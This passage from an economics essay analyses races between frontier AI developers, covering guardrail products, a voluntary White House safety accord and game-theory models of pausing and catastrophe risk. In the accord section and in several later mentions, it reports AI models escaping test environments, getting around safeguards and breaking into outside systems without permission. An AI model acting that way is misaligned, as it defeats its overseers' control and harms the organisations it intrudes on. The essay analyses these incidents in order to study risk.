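LawZero's own first product would be this kind of filter. Be Giant describes a guardrail that estimates how likely an action by another company's model, such as Claude or Gemini, is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls would guard against the Predictor's mistakes. A Predictor without goals might be a more trustworthy filter than a second agent, which could have the same faults as the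 first. But if this became the main use of Scientist AI, it would complement agents instead of replacing them, and the case for ending its subsidy after a few years would disappear.

### What buyers would choose

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that commercial pressure works against non-agentic AI. Businesses save money by reducing human oversight, which gives developers a reason to build autonomous systems even if AI can outperform people without being an agent. The paper therefore predicts that the systems with the greatest impact will be fully autonomous agents.

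One reply is that buyers also pay for reliability, as the travel agency did with its chatbot. Suppose an agent does a job for $5 but makes a serious mistake 2 percent of the time. A guardrail costs another $1 per job and prevents nine-tenths of the mistakes. With Scientist AI, the prediction costs $5 and an employee spends an hour acting on it, at $50, without making serious mistakes. The expected cost of each job then depends on how much a mistake costs the buyer:

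| Cost of a mistake to the buyer | Agent alone | Agent with guardrail | Scientist AI and employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $25 | $8 | $55 |
| $10,000 | $205 | $26 | $55 |
| $100,000 | $2,005 | $206 | $55 |

This buyer values reliability and would pay for the guardrail in every case except the last. But Scientist AI plus an employee is the cheapest choice only when a mistake costs more than $24,500. That threshold would be lower if the guardrail were less effective and higher if employees also made mistakes. Demand for reliability is therefore a better reason to sell filters than to expect Scientist AI to replace agents, except where mistakes are very expensive.

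As with the travel agency, losses to strangers don't affect the buyer's choice. If a mistake cost the buyer $1,000 and other people $99,000, the buyer would still choose the guarded agent, although Scientist AI and an employee would be best for society. Outsiders do face real danger from AI agents. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July 2026. A charge for harm to others would enlarge the market for Scientist AI, but its effect would be limited by how much a company can pay.

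### Changing the order of inventions

Governments and donors may be able to influence which inventions arrive first, even if agents keep most of their customers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in a 2002 paper on existential risks and called it differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be ready before many groups had the weapons.

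Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the idea in a 2022 paper on differential technology development. The risk-reducing technologies they describe include low-risk substitutes, such as clean energy, but also safety technologies that make a dangerous technology less harmful and defensive technologies that protect people from its effects. Safety and defensive technologies have less to achieve than a substitute in the climate model, because they don't have to replace the dangerous technology. A vaccine that is ready before an engineered virus can save lives, and a guardrail that is ready before much more capable agents could be valuable even if it never competes with them. But somebody still has to use the guardrail, and a developer may prefer to save the money.

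Directed technical change gives a further reason to act early. While governments wait, researchers keep improving the dirty technology, so the clean one has further to catch up. In one simulation by Acemoglu and colleagues, with an elasticity of 10 and a very low discount rate, delaying the best policy by ten years does as much damage as a permanent 8.5 percent cut in consumption.

The subsidy also has to be large enough. When two technologies are close substitutes, the leader attracts nearly all the research. At an elasticity of substitution of 10, researchers on a technology half as productive as its rival would earn less than 2 percent as much as their competitors, so a subsidy would have to multiply their profits more than sixtyfold to match them. If Scientist AI and agents turned out to be such close substitutes, a grant to one organisation would be unlikely to redirect the field. The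 Canadian and German commitment announced by LawZero (2026) is about 0.1 percent of $200 billion, the lower estimate of worldwide AI investment in 2023. It could still pay for testing whether the design works, which private investors have little reason to fund.

Steering also requires predicting what an invention will do, and Scientist AI, like RLHF, could make other systems more capable. Sandbrink and co-authors' approach would favour releasing the guardrail but limiting access to the Predictor, at least until someone had shown how to build safe agents around it.

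Agents are already on the market, so Scientist AI can't arrive before them. It might still arrive before agents that could cause a catastrophe, but a subsidy for LawZero doesn't slow the companies building those agents.

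## The White House Accord and the race between developers

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised more safety checks on their systems, but not slower development. That omission matters because frontier developers are competing for a lead that only one of them can hold, and the two-market-failure model leaves out this kind of contest.

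### What the companies agreed to

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from breaking into other computer systems.
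2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord contains no penalties, though it says "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time.

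The signing followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models got outside their test environments. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies already followed several of the practices they promised. OpenAI, for instance, had a mechanism to keep its models off the web, but the model that broke into Hugging Face got around it.

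Supporters presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that safety is how companies earn trust. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also stressed public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for slower AI development, described the accord as only "a start". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

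Critics focused on enforcement. Trump had called the accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this doesn't make it enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get and what it covers. The title of Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) describes letting the industry police itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, reported the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

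The government has since added some pressure. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which followed in December. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

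Congress could answer most of these critics by writing the four layers into law, with fines for noncompliance. Each company would then have to pass its audits but could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

### A contest without accidents

Imagine two developers competing for a market that is worth $100 billion to whichever gets there first. At their normal pace, each has an even chance. Either can spend $20 billion to speed up, which raises its chance to 75 percent if the other doesn't do the same. One developer's expected profit depends on what both of them do:

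| | Rival keeps its pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its pace | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| Developer speeds up | $55 billion | $30 billion |

Each developer earns $5 billion more by speeding up, whatever its rival does. Both therefore speed up, and each expects $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would expect if neither did.

A developer that speeds up alone costs its rival $25 billion. This loss is a positional externality, which one competitor imposes on others by moving ahead in a contest where the prize depends only on relative position. Pollution does its damage through smoke or heat, but this loss occurs even if the technology is perfectly safe.

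The loss also doesn't add up the way pollution damage does. Two factories that each emit a ton do twice the damage of one, but if two developers each gain a month, neither has gained on the other, and the only results are the extra $40 billion of spending and an earlier product. Customers may value having the product sooner, so a race isn't always wasteful. Jaffe and colleagues had this kind of contest in mind when they conceded that rival firms might do too much research.

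A Pigouvian tax on danger would do nothing in this example, because the example involves no danger. A tax of more than $5 billion on speeding up would stop the race, but officials would have to know what the lead is worth and how much speed improves a developer's chances to set it, as well as everything they need to know about accidents.

Racing becomes much more serious when speed also makes an accident more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan, builds on that work and on older models of patent races. It separates the effect of the contest from the effect of shared danger and applies the result to the accord.

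### What a month's lead is worth

Gan's model covers a future takeoff period, in which AI speeds up research on AI. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, a developer puts 50 percent into capabilities research and 5 percent into safety, and gets through the period in 18 months. If every developer does this, there is a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe, in which people lose control of a system that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

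Running a powerful system adds danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more, because nobody knows how it will behave. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its findings stay useful for later systems. A year of this research at the 5 percent level lowers the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. A slower developer therefore knows more when it reaches each stage, though it also spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, the gain in knowledge outweighs the added time at each stage, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

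The model adds up the danger over the whole period as the cumulative hazard, *H*, and converts it to a probability:

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

A hazard of 0.10 gives a probability of 9.5 percent, and a hazard of 1.39 gives 75 percent. The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which the hazard, *H*, would fall if every developer took one month longer. At full speed, *V* is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month, so a one-month delay would lower the probability from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

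An example with three evenly matched developers shows what a developer would give up by waiting. If there is no catastrophe, each will end the period with a business worth $100 billion, and one will also win a $300 billion prize for commercial leadership. Each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each expects $200 billion if there is no catastrophe.

In the contest formula, κ measures how much a lead helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by *e*^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month's lead improves the odds by about 8 percent and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. The prize share, π, is the prize divided by the value of the whole industry. Here π is $300 billion out of $600 billion, or one-half.

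With *N* developers and a monthly discount rate of *r*, the decision to wait one more month works like this:

1. The developer receives everything a month later. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, this costs it $0.5 billion.
2. It falls a month behind its rivals. Its chance of the prize drops by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², or about 1.67 percentage points, which costs it $5 billion. That is 2.5 percent of the $200 billion it expects, and the general formula for this percentage is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
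3. The danger falls, but only by *V*/*N*, because the developer's own system accounts for one-third of the industry's danger and its rivals haven't slowed down.
4. The delay is worthwhile if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

For three developers, the right-hand side is 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points. Shared danger adds 0.5, because each developer counts only a third of the danger that a month's delay by everyone would remove. The contest adds the remaining 7.5. The total rises with the number of developers.

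Now suppose a common rule limits the pace of development equally for every developer, so all three wait together. Nobody falls behind, so the $5 billion loss disappears, and the danger falls by the full *V*. The delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25 percent a month. The three companies would therefore choose to go far more slowly, for profit alone, if they could decide together.

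The results below also include two cases in which only one of the forces operates. The 37 months in the second row comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share reported for that case.

| Case | Least *V* that justifies a month's delay | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
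| Contest, but each developer counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared danger, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A well-designed Pigouvian tax that charged each developer for the danger it imposed on the other two would achieve something close to the second row. It would more than halve the risk, but the risk would still be over five times as high as under the common rule, because the developers would still be racing for the prize. A tax that also covered harm to the public would slow them further, if they could pay it.

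The common rule in the last row is close to a halt. Developers can finish in 69 months with so little research only because the model assumes their computing power doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold in that time. Companies that had nearly stopped training new systems might not buy that many chips. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

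### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Gan inferred the 7.5 percent value of a lead from the assumption that racing developers put half of their computing power into research. Gan calculated that a month's delay would be worth 8.3 percent at that speed, and chose κ so that the contest made up the difference. Therefore, if the danger is this great and developers understand it, something worth about 7.5 percent a month must be driving them, and a commercial prize is a plausible candidate. If a lead were only half as decisive, developers would put 8 percent into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81 percent.

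The 18 months and the 75 percent are also inputs, taken from a worked example that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. Gan calls them illustrative and repeats the calculation with a 25 percent risk, refitting the model so that developers still race at the same speed. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay if it is worth 1.7 percent. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 percent to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

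The share of that gain credited to ending the contest depends on which step comes first. In the 75 percent case, ending the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If each developer first starts counting all the danger it adds, the risk drops to 33 percent, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds will accept up to three times as much danger for any private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for 65 percent of the improvement.

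| Contest's share of the improvement | 75% risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Ending the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At a 25 percent risk, making developers take the danger into account cuts the research share to 3.1 percent, while ending the contest between them cuts it only to 5.2 percent. So the less dangerous AI is, the more of the problem is the kind of externality that climate economists already know how to tax.

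If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and shared danger are enough to make developers race at the assumed speed or faster, even without the contest. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cited found median risks of 5 and 10 percent, both below that threshold. Gan argues that the model should use a higher figure than most published estimates, because its figure describes what happens if developers go through the takeoff at full speed, while the estimates also allow for slower and safer paths. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how much higher the figure should be.

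The benefit of waiting depends on safety research too. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The assumed length of the period also matters. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ leads developers to put exactly half of their computing power into research. With κ left at 0.075, they race even harder when the period lasts 9 or 12 months.

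The common rule is the one that would earn the developers the most, which may not be best for everyone else. The calculation leaves out deaths and losses among the public, which would justify going more slowly, and customers' gains from getting better AI sooner, which would justify going faster. For a catastrophe, the omitted losses are probably much larger than the omitted gains. In the earlier example of a developer worth $400 billion, other people stood to lose $5 trillion.

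### What audits achieve in the model

The accord does not change any term in the condition for delay. A developer that passes its audits still discounts the future, counts only a third of the danger and falls behind if it waits. Gan therefore concludes that the accord would not slow the race. A voluntary promise about speed wouldn't hold either, since each developer would gain by breaking it.

Audits could still make development safer at a given speed, for example by pushing companies to do more safety research. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety:

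| Computing power for safety research | Capabilities research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Developers respond to better safety by speeding up, much as people may drive faster in a car with better brakes. When developers know more about safety, less danger is left to avoid, so a month's delay removes less of it. The delay is then worth less than 8.3 percent, and developers increase their research until it is worth that much again or they run out of computing power.

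Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall to about 46 percent if developers devoted 25 percent of their computing power to safety research and kept capabilities research at half. Speeding up capabilities research therefore cancels about 8 of the 29 percentage points by which the extra safety research would otherwise have reduced the risk. Most of the remaining gap from the 4.1 percent risk under a common rule is due to how fast the developers were already going.

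The model may exaggerate how much the developers would speed up. In the last row, capabilities and safety research use all of the computing power and leave none for customers. The developers lose nothing by this in the model, because it ignores the money they earn from customers during the takeoff period. A real company needs that money and would have to stop sooner. But the row also assumes five times as much safety research, which favors the accord, since the accord doesn't require any particular amount.

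Developers also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels part of the reduction in risk. If each month of safety research taught them 25 percent more, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed. But they would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across productivity improvements of 25 to 100 percent, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction.

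The earlier comparison of two safety projects left out the effect of faster racing between developers. The project for detecting false good behaviour reduced expected harm by $40 million and was worth $21 million after its costs. If faster racing offset 30 percent of that reduction, the project would be worth $9 million. It would still deserve a subsidy, but some projects with smaller margins wouldn't.

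Auditors might also help in ways the model doesn't represent. They could find a broken safeguard before a system escapes from a test, as several systems did in 2026, or give a board a reason to postpone a release. Gan doesn't claim to measure these effects, which are the best argument for the accord. They depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone acts on their reports, which companies don't have to publish.

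### Publishing every finding

One way to end the race in the model without limiting research directly is to require every developer to publish all its capabilities findings immediately. All three developers would then work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize.

Publication also corrects how each developer weighs the danger. When developers work separately, one that does more research gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When they share everything, its extra research advances the whole industry by a third as much as it would have advanced the developer alone. That research adds a third of the danger and saves a third of the time, so the danger per month saved is the same as for the industry as a whole. The developer therefore waits whenever *V* is at least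 *r*, as it would under a common rule.

This reverses the usual argument about spillovers, because here the leak to competitors stops developers from doing too much research. Subsidizing capabilities research or strengthening trade secret protection would undo this effect.

Real releases fall well short of this ideal. Companies usually publish some time after a discovery. A developer that used the delay to arrive six months ahead would improve its odds against each rival by 57 percent, at the value of κ used here. Companies also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that research. Foreign developers could read the published findings without publishing their own, a problem that Gan leaves out of the calculation.

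The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, but publishing everything would also help people who want to build weapons. A developer in the lead wouldn't choose to publish first, since it would give away its advantage while its rivals kept their work secret. Full publication would need a rule that bound every developer and a way to discover what companies were hiding, so it would be no easier to enforce than a limit on research. Sharing only safety findings would be much less risky, but it wouldn't end the race.

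### Whether fear of death is enough

Some people doubt that there is an externality here, because if AI caused human extinction, the people who run AI companies would die too. On this view, fully informed developers would have no reason to race, and the real problem is that nobody can predict what advanced AI will do.

The model already assumes that a catastrophe wipes out everything the developers have. They race anyway because each weighs its full private gain from speed against only its own part of the shared danger. A developer that waits a month is certain to lose a month's lead, while its rivals' systems stay as dangerous as before. Even executives who value their lives highly can therefore conclude that waiting would protect them very little.

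The objection is partly right, however, because executives presumably care about more than the value of their companies. In the example, a developer that survives without the prize has $100 billion. If its owners valued survival enough to raise this figure to $300 billion, the prize would make up a quarter of the total instead of half. Research would then fall from 50 to 8.4 percent, and the risk from 75 to 49 percent. Fear of death can therefore slow the race considerably, but a 49 percent chance of catastrophe is still about eight times what the same developers would accept under a common rule. Even with no prize, the risk is 12 percent, twice as high as under the rule, because each developer still ignores the danger to the other two. All three also ignore the danger to the public, which is far larger.

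Underestimating the risk could explain fast development just as well as competing for a prize could. In this model, a developer that put the risk at 10 percent would move at full speed with no prize to compete for, even if the true risk were 75 percent. Nobody can tell the two explanations apart just by watching how fast companies move, which seriously limits what Gan's calculation can establish. Guerreiro and colleagues base their case for testing and approval on this kind of optimism among developers.

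The companies' own statements are some evidence that ignorance of the danger doesn't fully explain the race. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Amodei has argued publicly for a slower pace, yet his company continues to release more capable systems. Better information would help with developers that underestimate the danger, but a developer that already believes the warnings and fears falling behind would also need to know that its rivals were slowing down.

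## When a few developers would slow down only together

In January 2026 the heads of two frontier developers said they would welcome a slowdown if everyone else joined it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said this "would be better for the world" but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Hassabis also thought a pause would need international collaboration, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

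Jones calls the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma, and so does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the contest for a $100 billion market, each side gains by racing no matter what the other does, and only a rule that binds both can stop them. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, their position is more hopeful, because each would stop if the others did. They would need good information about their rivals and some reason to trust them, which a government might be able to provide without taxing anyone.

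Few companies would have to take part. Five of the six that signed the White House Accord build frontier models, and three of those, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models on the market at the end of 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind.

### When each company can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed. Each decides when to stop and cannot start again. A company earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both companies have stopped, the risk disappears and they continue to earn from what they have built.

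A company that keeps developing AI a little longer increases all its future profits but risks losing them. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in profits exceeds the yearly risk of disaster. Suppose progress raises a company's profits by 40 percent a year while its rival stands still, and the risk starts at 10 percent a year and doubles every year. After two years the risk reaches 40 percent, so a company whose rival had stopped would stop too.

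This is enough to end the race. At the two-year point, either company can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. Each would rather have both stop than have both keep racing, so neither continues. The same reasoning applies to more than two companies, because each one that stops knows that the rest will notice.

In this example, the companies still run a 35 percent chance of disaster in the two years before they stop. A company with no competitor would take the same risk, because it too would weigh the danger only against its own profits. If getting ahead also took customers from the rival, the companies would continue for longer. Suppose this added another 40 percentage points a year to profit growth when the two were level. In the model, they would then stop after 2.3 to 3 years, by which time the chance of disaster would be between 44 and 64 percent.

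### Slow news and distrust

A company that stops may have to wait before its rival finds out. Meanwhile it loses ground, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that two companies that never stopped would survive for only one year on average, if a year is the unit of time. A company's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. For a company that now earns $1 billion a year, and with news that takes two years on average to arrive, their formulas give these values:

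| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both companies stop now | $10 billion |
| The rival stops now, and the company follows when it finds out | $5.5 billion |
| The company stops now, and the rival follows when it finds out | $3.2 billion |
| Both race until the disaster | $1.2 billion |
| The company stops now, and the rival never does | $0.7 billion |

Stopping first is worth $3.2 billion and racing forever only $1.2 billion, so a company that expected its rival to follow would stop. Stopping first would be worth less if the rival took longer to hear about it. Once the average delay exceeds 15 years, racing forever becomes self-sustaining, because neither company gains by stopping if it expects the other to keep racing until news of the stop arrives.

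A delay of 15 years is hard to imagine in an industry where employees change jobs and customers notice when new models stop appearing. At a discount rate of 50 percent a year, the threshold would fall to three years, which is still long. Slow news alone therefore seems unlikely to cause an endless race. It more plausibly causes a shorter one, because following a rival is worth more than stopping first ($5.5 billion against $3.2 billion), so each company holds out for a while, hoping the other will stop. When the delay is short, the expected extra racing is roughly proportional to it.

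Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company thinks its rival may be of a kind that will never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers and a two-year delay, the outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 percent, neither company ever stops, even if both are in fact willing.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they might stop together at an agreed moment or race forever. Neither would go first.
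- Above 17 percent, going first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race on. If each puts the chance at 50 percent, two willing companies race forever with a probability of at most 4.4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the technology is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping the race is worth a lot. If the yearly hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas would require each company to put the chance that the others will slow down at about 38 percent. So companies need more trust in each other when the danger is smaller, which is also when they are more likely to disagree about the danger.

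Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can even do harm. When two companies agree to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if news is quick. A company that put the chance of a willing rival at 8 percent would stop on the agreed day if news took more than 28 months, keep going if it took between 7 and 28 months, and gain by stopping first if it took less than 7. This reversal occurs only when a company puts that chance between about 7 and 12 percent, so it is a weak argument against inspections. It does suggest that inspectors should report quickly if they report at all.

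Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's objection that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause." In the model, this means that the rival is the kind that never stops. If that is true, stopping first achieves nothing. But even if the belief is false, two governments that each held it would race to a disaster that both would have stopped to avoid.

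### Pauses that can end

A real developer that stops training new models can start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore models two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below that maximum, and danger arises only when the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge. The companies can avoid the danger entirely by advancing no faster than safety knowledge does, which the paper calls pacing.

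Suppose that racing would raise each company's profits by 20 percent a year and that safety advances at half the maximum speed. Pacing then raises profits by 10 percent a year with no danger, so both companies earn more by pacing if the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant risk above 10 percent a year. One of them could still pull ahead, depending on how dangerous racing is. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

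In the middle range, a government might move the companies from racing to pacing just by bringing them together and making their plans credible. The regular meetings that the accord requires could do this if they dealt with speed. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain. But racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, so funding safety research may not be enough to end a race.

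Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can keep new capabilities secret. A developer that can use a stronger AI system internally for several months before anyone else learns of it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The companies in both models care only about their own profits, and any concern for other people would make restraint easier.

### More developers, and one that holds back

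With more than two developers, each has more rivals to overtake and accounts for less of the total danger. Gan applies the condition for accepting a month's delay to industries of different sizes:

| Developers | Least value of a month that justifies waiting | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
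| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A single developer would have nobody to race and count all of the danger to the industry, so it would choose the same pace as under a common rule. The table divides a fixed total danger among the developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, research shares can fall as the industry grows, because the prize share and the chance of winning it shrink. Total risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five in all the cases Gan calculates.

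Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They assume the industry has a fixed pool of money, chips and staff, which each company divides between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, each company puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power, so the industry's total resources grow. Real entrants probably fall between the two models, since they raise new money but also hire engineers from existing companies.

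Beyond a certain number of companies, the race continues even though winning it has a negative expected value. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Below that number of companies, giving each one more resources reduces the danger from their systems, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above it, more resources increase the danger. Limiting what companies can spend could therefore reduce the danger in an industry with many companies but increase it in an industry with few.

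The two papers differ most on what one developer can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go more slowly can make everyone safer, because competitors respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model, one of three developers cuts its capabilities research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the share it would choose under a common rule. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

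Most of that improvement comes from the developer's own restraint. By Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 61 percent if the rivals didn't react, so their slowing down removes only another 4 points. A milder pledge achieves only a slightly larger share of the gain from a limit on everyone. If the developer cut its share to 10 percent, its rivals would go to 46 percent and the risk would fall to 68 percent. If the same limit bound everyone, the risk would fall to 52 percent, so the pledge achieves 30 percent of that gain.

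Whether rivals follow when one developer slows down depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business each developer keeps without winning, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is also the ratio in Gan's example ($300 billion to $100 billion), so a small slowdown by one developer doesn't change the others' speed. With four it is 8, and the same prize would lead the others to speed up.

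*Racing to Ruin* is more optimistic still, since one company's decision to stop can end the whole race. One reason is that the last active company is the only remaining source of danger, so it can remove all of the risk by stopping. In Gan's model, the two remaining developers still race each other, and each ignores most of the danger it adds. Gan's developers also choose one speed for the whole period, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let companies watch each other and respond. Gan's result is probably the better guide to a pledge by one company, since there are five frontier developers in the United States and others in China. Fudenberg and Koh's result would fit better if the two or three leaders made a joint pledge that each could check.

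### Letting a rival go first

Competition doesn't always make companies hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can each release a system now or test it and decide later. A release shows whether the system is safe. If the two systems are similar, the other company learns about its own product while its rival takes the risk of releasing first.

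Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that both systems are safe. If they are, each company earns $4 billion per period after releasing its system. If they are unsafe, a company that released one pays $7 billion in damages and withdraws it. Laboratory tests provide no evidence either way. If both companies release now, each expects to lose $0.4 billion in the first period and earn $2.4 billion in the second, for a total of $2 billion. A company that lets its rival go first avoids the expected loss and enters only if the rival's system turns out to be safe. Waiting is better if arriving late would reduce its later profits by less than about $0.67 billion. If the reduction would be larger, the company releases immediately.

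As the chance of an unsafe system rises, the companies in the model go from releasing too early to releasing too little. When the chance is high enough, they don't release at all, which is also what would maximise their joint profits. The more similar the systems are, the more a company can learn by waiting. But similarity also means that if one system is safe the other probably is too, so a company that waits is more likely to face a successful rival with a head start. On balance, Choi and colleagues find that similarity makes premature release more likely. They also find that a company may release early only because it expects its rival to, which they call fear of missing out.

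The incentive to wait is useful against failures that a company can survive and others can learn from. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, every other developer got a warning without having a failure of its own. The incentive offers little protection against an irreversible catastrophe, since nobody would be left to learn from the company that went first. Like Guerreiro and colleagues, Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, and their model leaves out systems that escape before release.

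### What the companies have done

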